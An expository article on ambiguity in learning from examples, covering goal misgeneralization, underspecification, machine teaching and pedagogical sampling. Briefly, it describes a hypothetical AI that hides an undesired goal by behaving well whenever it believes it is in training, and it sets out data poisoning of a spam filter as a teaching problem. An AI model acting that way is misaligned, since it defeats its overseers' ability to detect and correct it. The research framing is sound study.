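# Chosen examples and randomly sampled training data as ways to remove ambiguity

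## How examples leave a goal open

Learning from examples means inferring a general rule, or a goal, from particular cases. Any finite set of cases fits more than one rule, so the cases alone rarely determine what a learner will do in a new one. Human teachers reduce this ambiguity by choosing examples that rule out likely misunderstandings. Most machine learning systems, which are programs that adjust themselves to fit data, learn from examples that nobody chose for their teaching value. This difference matters for AI safety because a system that has learned the wrong rule can perform well throughout training and then act on that rule after it is deployed.

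*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) gives a small example. A teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" with three examples could show 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Both are correct, and both are equally probable if the numbers are drawn in that order, at random and with replacement, from a pool of N even numbers. Each ordered sequence has probability 1/N³, although 2, 18 and 202 can turn up in six orders and 2, 2, 2 in only one. But a naive learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that the rule is "the number 2", which 2, 18, 202 rules out.

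A hypothesis is any candidate rule or goal that a learner might infer from its examples, such as "even numbers" or "the number 2". The number 18 is a separating example for these two hypotheses because they disagree about it, so its correct label rules one of them out. Both hypotheses include the number 2, so the learner can't use it to choose between them, however often the teacher repeats it.

Even the better set, 2, 18 and 202, fits several rules besides "even numbers". All three are whole numbers, all are below a thousand, and all are twice an odd number, a rule that excludes half of the even numbers, including 4 and 8. Adding 4 to the examples would rule out "twice an odd number". To rule out "whole numbers", the teacher would need a negative example, such as a 7 labelled "not one of these". Ho and colleagues write that good teaching examples should "maximally disambiguate" the concept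 from its rivals, and which examples do that depends on which rivals the learner is likely to consider. A teacher who picks 2, 18 and 202 is assuming that the learner will not think of "twice an odd number".

### The arithmetic of random draws

Random sampling means drawing examples independently from a fixed distribution, without regard to what they teach. It does produce separating examples, at a rate that is easy to work out. Suppose that a share e of the examples in the distribution separates two hypotheses. A single draw misses them with probability 1 − e, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − e)^n. The chance of getting at least one is therefore

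1 − (1 − e)^n.

If e is 1%, it takes 299 draws to bring this chance to 95%. It takes 29 draws if e is 10%, and 2,995 if e is 0.1%. For small e, the number of draws needed is roughly three divided by e. Even if e is one in a million, that is about three million draws, which is few compared with the training data of a large language model.

A learner usually has more than one wrong hypothesis to rule out, but the amount of data needed grows slowly with their number. If there are k wrong hypotheses, and each disagrees with the right one on at least a fraction e of the examples, then the chance that any of them fits all n randomly drawn examples is at most k(1 − e)^n. With a thousand wrong hypotheses and e at 1%, 986 examples bring that chance below 5%. Going from one wrong hypothesis to a thousand therefore takes only about three times as much data, while reducing e tenfold takes about ten times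 as much.

If e is zero, the expression above is zero for every n, so more draws cannot help separate the two hypotheses. This happens when the source of the examples lacks the kind of case on which the hypotheses differ. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe an instance with Gopher, an early large language model from DeepMind. They gave it ten worked dialogues in which the model asks the user for the unknown values in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then evaluates it. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns, so the dialogues fitted both "ask for whatever is unknown, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer". Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" A single dialogue with no unknowns would have distinguished the two rules, which no number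 of additional dialogues with two unknowns could do.

### Intended goals and proxy goals

When a system is learning a goal, the ambiguity is between the intended goal and a proxy goal. The intended goal is the one the designers want the system to pursue. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is "go to the cheese" and the proxy is "go to the corner". In most mazes, the mouse earns the same reward whichever goal it pursues.

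Their definition of a separating situation is slightly lopsided. A maze can separate the proxy from the intended goal if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is not best for the intended goal. The definition starts from the proxy's best policies because training in the maze must be able to count against chasing the proxy, and a maze that only penalised the intended goal could not do that.

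If the system learns the proxy, the result is goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training signal was correct. The correct signal distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a reward that the designers got wrong, and the competence distinguishes it from a failure of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the second distinction with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, the agent could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected so many penalties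 that it scored worse than an agent acting at random would have.

In this literature, a "goal" is a description of behaviour. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a system if the system's behaviour can be viewed as performing well on that goal, even if the system does not represent the goal internally or want anything.

The training data fit both goals, so something else must determine which one the learner adopts. Shah and colleagues point to the learner's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others) and to chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of the phenomenon in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and they expect the biases to favour proxies fairly often. A proxy may rest on simpler features than the intended goal, as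 a fixed corner is simpler to find than a piece of cheese, or it may bring reward more often along the way. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but produced humans who care about food and love.

### Separating examples that go unheeded

The calculations about random draws assume a learner that discards a hypothesis as soon as one example contradicts it. Modern training instead adjusts a system to do well on average, so the system can keep a hypothesis that a few examples contradict.

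Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can return a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. If the best and worst possible results in any situation are 1 and 0, this policy loses nothing in situations that do not separate the goals and at most 1 in each situation that does. Its average loss is therefore no more than e, the share of situations that separate the goals. If training stops within e of the best achievable average, and in practice it always stops short of the best, the proxy policy is among those it may return. The theorem shows only that this can happen, but their experiments suggest that it does. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which rewards gradually shape an agent's actions, on randomly sampled mazes. In two of three environments, the agents kept to the proxy until about 10% of the training mazes separated the goals. In the third, 1% was enough. Training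 drew a new batch of mazes for every update, so agents at the 1% setting met separating mazes repeatedly, but in two environments they still learned to follow the proxy.

Earlier work supports this. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then retrained with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner, gradually widening the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised them.

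In another case that Shah and colleagues describe, an agent on a grid earns reward for apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. Shields earn nothing. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields when it could have been gathering apples. No shield had ever brought a reward in training, which was evidence against "shields are good", but the agent did well enough there without using that evidence. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, did not do this.

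Examples can resolve the ambiguity only if they include one that separates the possible goals, but including one does not guarantee that the system will learn the intended goal. How many separating examples are needed, and how heavily each must be weighted, depends on the learner.

### Why held-out data do not reveal the problem

The standard check on a trained system is to hold out some of the data, train on the rest, and measure the error on the held-out part. This catches a system that has only memorised its examples, but it is a poor test for a proxy, because the held-out examples come from the same source and separating examples are just as rare among them. A classifier that has learned the wrong hypothesis perfectly will err on a share e of the held-out data. It will score 99.9% if e is 0.1%, a score most developers would be very happy with, and 100% if e is zero.

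*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) brought the general condition to wide attention. It calls a training pipeline underspecified when the pipeline can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. One of its illustrations is a standard epidemic model, in which early growth depends only on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. To take invented numbers, a disease with a transmission rate of 0.6 a day that lasts two days and one with a rate of 0.2 that lasts ten both grow at about 10% a day. Held-out data from the first weeks cannot distinguish them, but if both spread unchecked, the first infects about 31% of the population and the second about 80%.

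This also happens in real systems. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports an experiment with fifty image classifiers that shared their data and design and differed only in the random seed, which sets a system's starting state and the order of its data. The fifty performed almost equally well on the usual held-out images. On images with added blur, pixelation or changes of contrast, their results on some tests varied by orders of magnitude more. Models for detecting eye disease from photographs of the retina behaved similarly when tested on photographs from a type of camera absent from training.

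Larger models may be less arbitrary in this respect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word-by-word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became similar again faster, while the smaller models' never did. This eases the worry about chance more than the worry about bias, because all the runs can agree and still be wrong. Langosco and colleagues found the same misdirected behaviour across several seeds, including in CoinRun, a video game in which agents ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

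### Four views of the remedy

Researchers in several fields have proposed ways to remove the ambiguity. In the approach described by Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, a teacher who already knows the answer builds a training set, often a very small one, to suit a given learner. The smallest number of examples that suffices for the hardest hypothesis in a class is called the teaching dimension. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, attribute much of the gain to a learner who knows that a helpful person chose the examples and can therefore ask why they chose these and not others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose varying the training situations instead, using an adversarial procedure to find those in which the system falls short. The most recent proposal is to state the reasons behind the examples. Papers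 that propose this include *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), both from work at the AI company Anthropic.

Part of the disagreement is about learners. Zhu and colleagues observe that most learning algorithms treat their data as independent random draws, even when a teacher has built the set by hand. If a well-chosen set still works on such a learner, accounting for the teacher's selection is helpful but not necessary. Otherwise, careful selection alone may achieve little.

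A teacher can exclude "the number 2" because it is an obvious mistake, but the designers of an AI system may not know which proxy their system is likely to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that designers know this, but they do assume that training can reach the situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior, and that the reward in those situations is correct.

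Those assumptions can fail, and it is unclear what any choice of examples could then accomplish. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that pursues an undesired goal but is clever enough to know it will be penalized for deviating from its designers' wishes. Throughout training it would behave exactly as a well-intentioned system does, so e would be zero for that pair of hypotheses in every situation the system took to be training.

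## Machine teaching and the case for a teacher who knows the answer

The advantage of choosing examples over sampling them is easiest to see when the learner has only one number to find. Suppose each number between 0 and 1 is labelled negative if it is below some threshold and positive otherwise, and the learner has to find the threshold from labelled numbers. Zhu and colleagues use this problem to compare random sampling with two kinds of deliberate choice.

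With n random numbers, the average gap between neighbours is about 1/n. The learner can only place the threshold between the largest number labelled negative and the smallest labelled positive, so its error is also on the order of 1/n. Reducing the error to e therefore takes on the order of 1/e examples. The earlier calculation for random draws applies here too, because two thresholds a distance e apart label a fraction e of the numbers differently.

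A learner that picks its own queries can use binary search. It first queries the label of 0.5, then the midpoint of the remaining interval, and so on. Each label halves the interval, so reaching an error of e takes about log₂(1/e) queries. For an error of 0.001, that is about 10 queries, compared with about 1,000 random examples.

A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, however small the allowed error e is. To teach a threshold of 0.3 to within 0.01, the teacher shows 0.29 with a negative label and 0.31 with a positive one. Any threshold that fits both examples is within 0.01 of 0.3.

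The querying learner needs ten examples because each answer is only yes or no, and picking one interval out of a thousand takes about ten such answers. The teacher's examples carry more information because their positions depend on the target. Zhu and colleagues compare this to sending a coded message, in which the target is the message, the training set is the code and the learning algorithm is the decoder. They use the same comparison to answer the objection that a teacher who already knows the target doesn't need machine learning. A geologist may know exactly where the boundaries between types of rock lie, but she can't put that knowledge directly into a student's head and can only choose which rocks to show.

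### The teaching dimension and set cover

Goldman and Kearns (1992) made this idea general in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. A teaching set for a hypothesis is a set of correctly labelled examples that fits that hypothesis and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a class C is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest hypothesis:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (min |T|, where T is a teaching set for c).

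*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates this with thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. There are eleven possible thresholds, from 1 (all numbers positive) to 11 (all negative). Teaching a threshold of 9 takes two examples, 8 labeled negative and 9 labeled positive. Teaching a threshold of 11 takes only one, 10 labeled negative. The teaching dimension of the class is two, the most examples that any threshold needs.

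The definition requires only that the learner choose hypotheses consistent with its examples. Any learner that does so will end up with the right one. Goldman and Kearns chose this standard to exclude collusion. If teacher and learner could agree in advance that the seventh item stands for the seventh hypothesis, one example would always be enough, whatever its label.

Finding the smallest teaching set is a set-cover problem, where the goal is to choose the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. Here the elements are the wrong hypotheses, and each example corresponds to the set of wrong hypotheses that its label contradicts. Suppose the correct hypothesis is again "even numbers" and its four rivals are "the number 2", "twice an odd number", "whole numbers" and "numbers below a thousand". A positive 4 eliminates the first two rivals and a negative 7 eliminates the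 other two, so this pair covers all four. No single example could do so, because only a positive example can rule out "the number 2" and only a negative one can rule out "whole numbers".

Minimum set cover is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that always finds the smallest set quickly, and most experts believe there is none. A simple alternative is to repeatedly pick the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong hypotheses. If there are m wrong hypotheses to begin with, this method never uses more than about 1 + ln m times the minimum number of examples. For a thousand wrong hypotheses, that is less than eight times the minimum.

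### When the learner is an optimizer

The teaching dimension was made for learners that keep a list of surviving hypotheses. Most machine learning algorithms instead return a single answer, the setting of their parameters that minimises some measure of error on the training data. To cover these, Zhu and colleagues state machine teaching as one optimization inside another. The teacher chooses a training set D to minimise

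TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

The learner solves the inner problem, which turns D into a trained model θ̂. The teacher solves the outer problem, where the risk measures how far θ̂ is from what the teacher wants, the cost is typically the number of examples, and η sets the balance between them. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the risk is zero if the target is the only hypothesis consistent with the examples, and infinite otherwise. The same scheme applies when the examples are demonstrations from which a learner infers a reward.

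A teacher who knows how the learner picks its answer can teach with far fewer examples. Liu and Zhu point out that the classic teaching dimension of a threshold on the real line is infinite, because infinitely many other thresholds fit between any two examples. But a support vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, will choose the midpoint, so two examples at equal distances on either side of the threshold teach it exactly. The same method works in any number of dimensions, where the boundary is a flat surface and the teacher places two points as mirror images on either side of it.

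The ideal teacher may give a learner a false label to offset the learner's bias. Ridge regression, for instance, fits a line y = θx but adds a penalty of λθ², which pulls its estimate of the slope θ towards zero. From a single example (x, y), it estimates θ as xy/(x² + λ). Suppose that the true slope is 1 and λ is 1. The example (1, 1) lies on the true line but gives an estimate of 1/2, while (1, 2) lies off the line and gives exactly 1. A teacher who shows only points on the line can bring the estimate close to 1, since (10, 10) gives 100/101, but can never reach 1 with a finite number of examples. Zhu and colleagues therefore distinguish honest teachers from lying ones, and note that lying teachers may raise ethical questions in education.

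Liu and Zhu calculated the teaching dimension for ridge regression, support vector machines and logistic regression, a classifier that outputs probabilities. If the line or boundary passes through the origin, ridge regression needs one example. To learn its exact parameters, a support vector machine needs λ times the squared length of the target's parameter vector, rounded up. λ is the strength of the pull towards zero, and a stronger pull takes more examples to overcome. With λ at 1 and a squared length of 10, a support vector machine needs 10 examples and logistic regression needs 36. If the teacher cares only about where the boundary lies, either classifier needs only one example, or two if the boundary need not pass through the origin. The number of dimensions does not appear in any of these results.

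### A class that is easy to learn and hard to teach

Careful choice doesn't always help this much. Suppose there are n items and n + 1 hypotheses: the empty set, under which no item is positive, and the n singletons, under each of which exactly one item is positive. A teacher can convey any singleton with one example, its positive item. But to convey the empty set, the teacher can use only negative examples, and each rules out just one singleton, so the teacher needs all n. Goldman and Kearns prove the same of the mirror-image class, in which all items are positive or all but one are, and observe that no class of n + 1 hypotheses can be harder to teach.

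This class is very easy to learn from random examples. The usual measure of how hard a class is to learn this way is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of items that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. The empty set and the singletons can label any one item positive or negative, but none of them labels two items positive, so their VC dimension is 1, regardless of n. Learning a class of VC dimension d to an error of e takes on the order of d/e random examples.

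Suppose that there are a million items and the true set of positive items is the empty set. Whatever the distribution, fewer than 800 random examples give any consistent learner a 95% chance of an error below 1%, but ruling out every singleton takes a million examples. The first number is much smaller because the learner is allowed a small error, and one that wrongly believes item 17 is positive will almost never encounter that item.

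In some applications, that remaining error is what matters. If "positive" means that an AI system misbehaves on an input, the empty set represents a system that never misbehaves, and each singleton represents a system that misbehaves on exactly one input. Good behaviour on a million other inputs does not distinguish a system that misbehaves on one input from a system that never misbehaves.

The teaching dimension can also be much smaller than the VC dimension, not only much larger. Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which each hypothesis has one item that only it labels positive, while its labels on a few shared items give its number in binary. With 1,024 hypotheses, the VC dimension is 10, but a teacher can identify any hypothesis with one example.

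### Recursive teaching

In the hard case, all the difficulty comes from one hypothesis, that none of the items are positive. Goldman and Kearns show that without it, every remaining hypothesis can be taught with a single example. In *Teaching Dimensions Based on Cooperative Learning*, Zilles, Lange and colleagues keep the hypothesis and teach it with one example too. Their learner expects a helpful teacher to show a positive item if there is one, so it can conclude from one negative example that there are none.

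Recursive teaching turns this reasoning into a general procedure. It first sets aside the hypotheses with the smallest teaching sets. It then finds new teaching sets for the remaining hypotheses, which now have to be distinguished only from each other, and again sets aside those with the smallest. This repeats until no hypotheses are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used. For the singletons and the empty set, each singleton needs one example, so the first round removes them all. The empty set is then the only hypothesis left and needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1.

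This works only if the learner chooses, among the hypotheses that fit the examples, the one that was put aside last. In the hard case, it must therefore choose the empty set until it sees a positive example.

Zilles and colleagues argue that this is not collusion, because the order follows from the class by a general rule that teacher and learner can each apply without agreeing on a code. They also report a much larger reduction for monomials, which are rules that require particular values of some of m yes-or-no variables. The classic teaching dimension is 2^m, because the teacher must show every input to teach a contradictory rule, which no input satisfies. Recursive teaching needs two examples, so with 20 variables the number falls from 1,048,576 to two. For example, the positive examples 0100 and 0111 agree only in their first two digits. A cooperative learner infers that the rule requires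 inputs to start with 01, since the teacher would have varied those digits too if they didn't matter.

Zhu and colleagues class this as a learner that anticipates teaching. But the procedure requires only a fixed order of preference among hypotheses, which a designer could also build into a learner that has no model of a teacher.

### Is what is easy to learn also easy to teach?

The classic teaching dimension has no general relationship with the VC dimension, but the recursive teaching dimension does. In *Open Problem*, Simon and Zilles (2015) asked whether the recursive teaching dimension is always at most a constant times the VC dimension. If it is, every class that is easy to learn from random examples is also easy to teach. At the time, they knew of no class where the recursive teaching dimension was more than 3/2 times the VC dimension, but the best proven bounds were far weaker.

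To prove such a bound, it is enough to show that every class contains at least one hypothesis with a small teaching set. One can put that hypothesis aside and repeat the argument on the rest, whose VC dimension can't be higher. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes the simplest version, which works by halving. Any two hypotheses disagree on some item, and giving that item the label that fewer hypotheses assign to it eliminates at least half of them. After at most log₂|C| rounds, one hypothesis remains, and the chosen examples are a teaching set for it. This bound's weakness is that it grows with the number of hypotheses, even when the VC dimension is small.

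In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017) proved an upper bound on the recursive teaching dimension that depends only on the VC dimension d and grows as d². An earlier bound of this kind was exponential in d. The general bounds all use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the k labelled items that leave the fewest hypotheses. Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* that this method can't prove the conjecture if k is less than a certain fraction of d, because the sets it builds can then keep growing with the number of hypotheses. Their result doesn't refute the conjecture, since the classes in their proof do have small teaching sets.

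The conjecture was still open in late 2026. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a closely related problem, cites the quadratic bound as the best known. A sample compression scheme keeps a few examples from a labelled sample and recovers all the other labels from them. Cai and colleagues prove that on the order of d² log² d examples, plus a few extra bits of information, are always enough. A system of AI agents at Google found the proof autonomously. This was the first polynomial bound for compression, but it is unknown whether a constant times d examples would be enough for compression too.

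It is similarly unknown whether no-clash teaching ever needs teaching sets larger than the VC dimension. No-clash teaching requires that, for any two hypotheses, at least one of their teaching sets contains an example on which the two hypotheses disagree. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, show that two examples are enough for one family of classes derived from networks that can be drawn without crossing lines.

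Even the quadratic bound supports the case for teaching, because it does not depend on the error allowed. Ignoring constants, a class of VC dimension 10 takes about 10,000 random examples to learn to within 0.1% error, and about 100 chosen ones to learn exactly.

### Choosing from a random sample

A teacher in these models may use any example, but real teachers often have to work with what is available, such as the exercises in a textbook. In *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018) therefore consider a teacher who receives a random sample and can only remove examples from it.

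In the first case, the sample is n numbers between −1 and 1, the true threshold is 0, and the learner puts its threshold halfway between the innermost negative and positive examples. A learner trained on the whole sample has an error on the order of 1/n. The teacher instead gives it only the negative and positive example whose midpoint is closest to 0. This reduces the error to the order of 1/n², because the teacher can choose from about n²/4 pairs of a negative and a positive example. With a thousand numbers, the error falls from about a thousandth to about a millionth.

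The second learner estimates the mean of a bell curve by averaging its data. With n random values, its error is about n^(−1/2). If the teacher gives it only the value closest to the true mean, the error is about 1/n, and with the best k values it is about n^(−k), ignoring factors that depend on k. For 10,000 values, choosing the single best one reduces the error from about 0.01 to about 0.0001. Ma and colleagues prove guarantees only for these two learners, but they give a search procedure that found better subsets for other regression and classification problems.

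These gains depend on how the learner picks its answer. If the most symmetric pair is −0.5 and 0.500001, a learner that takes the midpoint will get an excellent estimate. A learner that only discards contradicted hypotheses would be left with every threshold between the two points, and would have done better with the full sample. Removing examples never lets that kind of learner rule out more hypotheses, so selection can save time but can't improve the result. The teacher also can't select a separating example that the sample doesn't contain.

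### What the teacher has to know

All of these results assume that the teacher knows the target, but the teacher needn't be able to write it down. Zhu and colleagues describe someone who wants to extract certain information from web documents and can recognise it on sight, but can't state the rule. Such a teacher can still label examples and judge the trained system by its performance on a test set. But the test set, like other held-out data, may contain no separating examples.

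The second assumption is that the teacher knows the learner. Ridge regression learned a slope of 1 from the example (1, 2) when λ was 1, but if λ is really 2, it learns a slope of 2/3 from the same example. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher who is unsure of λ can't teach the slope exactly with any finite training set, although the teacher can test the learner between lessons and adjust. A teacher who knows nothing about the learner can only try out training sets and observe the results, which for a large AI model would mean a training run for each attempt.

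The classic teaching dimension seems to avoid this problem, since it requires only that the learner drop any hypothesis that an example contradicts. Modern training doesn't guarantee this, as the maze agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed. For learners like these, a teaching set shows which examples to include, but not how many copies of each the learner needs.

The teacher must also know which hypotheses the learner might adopt. Examples chosen by set cover rule out only the rivals the teacher has listed, and the teacher may have overlooked some. How well people anticipate such rivals is an empirical question. For a neural network, the full list would include every function the network can compute, which is far too many to check one by one.

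Random sampling has the advantage that the bound k(1 − e)^n on the chance that a wrong hypothesis survives applies even to hypotheses nobody has thought of, as long as each one disagrees with the target on at least a share e of the examples. Chosen examples are far more efficient against rivals the teacher has foreseen, and can rule out rivals for which e is zero, but they offer no such guarantee against rivals the teacher has not foreseen.

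### Data poisoning

Nothing in the mathematics requires the teacher to have good intentions. In data poisoning, an attacker alters a system's training data so that it learns something its owners don't want. Zhu and colleagues treat this as machine teaching with the attacker as the teacher. The attacker looks for a change δ to the original data D that minimises

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ + η‖δ‖, where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D + δ).

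Here θ* is the model that the attacker wants, and the cost is the size of the change, because larger changes are easier to detect. One of their examples is a spam filter that keeps adjusting to new mail. An attacker who knows its algorithm can send it emails designed to shift its threshold until certain spam gets through. The attacker may not need to specify a whole model, since the goal can be as narrow as a wrong answer on one input.

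Attackers can satisfy the theory's assumptions more easily than well-meaning teachers can, because they know exactly which behaviour they want. If that behaviour is narrow enough, they don't have to worry about what else the system learns. Zhu and colleagues suggest that defenders can solve the same optimization problem to find the training items an attacker would most likely alter, so that human analysts can check those first.

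## Pedagogical sampling and the case for a learner who knows it is being taught

In most of machine teaching, the learner applies the same rule to its examples whether a teacher or a random process picked them. The learner that Shafto and colleagues describe also considers what a helpful teacher would have shown if another hypothesis were true. It can therefore treat an example as evidence against a hypothesis the example fits, when a helpful teacher of that hypothesis would likely have chosen a different example.

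A learner that reasons this way is a pedagogical learner. A literal learner infers nothing from the fact that someone chose its examples. The same formula describes both, and they differ only in where they assume the examples come from.

### Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling

By Bayes' rule, a learner's belief in a hypothesis h after seeing data d is proportional to its prior belief P(h) times the likelihood P(d|h), the probability of seeing d if h is true. The likelihood depends on how the data arose, and Shafto and colleagues distinguish three cases.

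In weak sampling, someone draws an item at random from all n items and labels it correctly. Every hypothesis that fits the labelled item has the same likelihood, 1/n, and every other hypothesis has a likelihood of zero. An example therefore eliminates the hypotheses it contradicts but leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

In strong sampling, someone draws each example at random from the items in the true hypothesis. The likelihood of an example under a hypothesis h that contains it is then 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of items in h, so each example favors smaller hypotheses over larger ones that also fit. Half of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are even, so each even example doubles the odds of "even numbers" against "whole numbers", and ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024. A learner who assumes weak sampling would stay undecided between the two until it saw a negative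 example.

Psychologists call this preference for small hypotheses the size principle. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) includes it in a model of how people extend a set of numbers. In that model, the examples 2 and 8 favour "powers of two" over "even numbers". There are six powers of two and 50 even numbers between 2 and 100, so the two examples favour "powers of two" by a factor of (50/6)², or about 69.

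People do seem to take into account how examples were sampled. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes a word-learning experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which the same examples came either from someone who knew the word's meaning or from someone who didn't. Only the person who knew the meaning could have been sampling from within the concept, and learners tended to generalise differently in the two cases.

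In pedagogical sampling, unlike strong sampling, a teacher intends to help and chooses the true examples that will lead the learner to the right hypothesis. The likelihood of an example therefore also depends on the rival hypotheses, because an example helps only if it makes the learner less likely to settle on one of them.

### The teacher's and the learner's equations

The model has one equation for each side. The teacher chooses data according to how strongly they would make the learner believe the right hypothesis:

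P_teacher(d|h) ∝ P_learner(h|d)^α.

The exponent α controls how strongly the teacher favors examples that would make the learner believe h more. If α is 0, the teacher chooses at random among the examples that fit h. If α is 1, the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that would produce twice as much belief in h. As α grows without limit, the teacher shows only the best examples. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. They prefer a moderate value because a teacher who shows only the single best example is relying on a perfect understanding of the learner.

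The learner applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's choices as the likelihood:

P_learner(h|d) = P_teacher(d|h) P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d|h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ under consideration.

Each equation contains the other's result, so a solution has to satisfy both at once. One way to find it is to start with a teacher who samples at random, work out what a learner would infer, then what a teacher would show that learner, and so on until the numbers stop changing at a fixed point. Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling if negative examples are available and from strong sampling if they aren't. They claim only that people's choices and inferences resemble the end result, not that people go through these rounds in their heads. Ho and colleagues extend the model beyond concepts by using the teacher's equation for demonstrations that convey a reward.

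### A worked case with two hypotheses

Suppose two hypotheses, {a} and {a, b}, have equal priors, the teacher can show one positive example, and sharpness is 1. The learner sees a.

Under strong sampling, the example a has probability 1 if the truth is {a} and 1/2 if it is {a, b}. The learner therefore assigns {a} a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

A teacher who means {a, b} can anticipate this. Showing a would give {a, b} a probability of only 1/3, while showing b would give it a probability of 1, since b fits nothing else. With sharpness 1, the teacher shows the two examples in the ratio 1/3 to 1, so a appears only a quarter of the time. A learner who knows this will believe {a} with probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5. Further rounds continue the pattern:

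| Rounds of mutual reasoning | Chance that a teacher who means {a, b} shows a | Learner's belief in {a} on seeing a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strong sampling) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |
| k | 1/(2k + 2) | (2k + 2)/(2k + 3) |

The belief tends to 1, because a teacher who meant {a, b} would have shown b. The belief takes 49 rounds to pass 99%, but it rises faster with a sharper teacher. With α at 2, it is 10/11 after one round and 122/123 after two, while with α at zero it stays at 2/3.

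This case also shows roughly how much of the gain comes from the teacher and how much from the learner. When examples are random, a learner who assumes strong sampling gives the right hypothesis an average probability of 2/3. If the teacher always shows b for {a, b} and the learner keeps the same assumption, the average rises to 5/6. It reaches 1 only if the learner also reasons about the teacher's choice. Half the gain therefore comes from the learner, and the teacher could not have produced it alone, because the only positive example of {a} also fits {a, b}.

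Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, work through the same case but start with a learner who asks only whether an example fits. The learner's belief in {a} then goes from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6 and again tends to 1. They also prove when mutual reasoning leads to perfect communication, for problems with equal priors and as many possible data sets as hypotheses. Some hypothesis must have a data set that fits it alone. After that hypothesis is removed, another must have a data set that fits it alone among those remaining, and so on to the last. In the worked case, b fits only {a, b}, and after {a, b} is removed, a fits only {a}. Recursive teaching removes hypotheses in much the same way.

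What the learner can conclude depends on what else the teacher could have shown. Suppose the teacher may also label b as a negative example. A teacher who meant {a, b} would still have done better to show b as a positive, but now a teacher who meant {a} would have done better to show b as a negative. These considerations cancel out, so a learner who starts from weak sampling and sees a assigns {a} probability 1/2, and further reasoning doesn't change that.

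### The rectangle game

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a teacher thinks of a rectangle on a board and labels points as inside or outside it, and a learner guesses the rectangle. The best two inside points are in opposite corners. If the learner expects corners, the natural guess is the tightest rectangle around the two points, which makes corners the right choice for the teacher. Similarly, outside points belong just beyond the boundary, where they rule out slightly larger rectangles.

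In a one-dimensional version, the board is a row of three cells, the hypotheses are the six possible segments, and the teacher labels two cells. Suppose the true segment covers all three cells. If the teacher labels the first two as positive, the learner considers the full segment and the one that stops at the second cell equally likely. Labelling the last two leaves a similar doubt. Only the two end cells identify the full segment with certainty, so a teacher with sharpness 1 picks them half the time and each of the other pairs a quarter of the time. The next round of reasoning raises the end cells' share to 7/13, but over many rounds it returns to a half.

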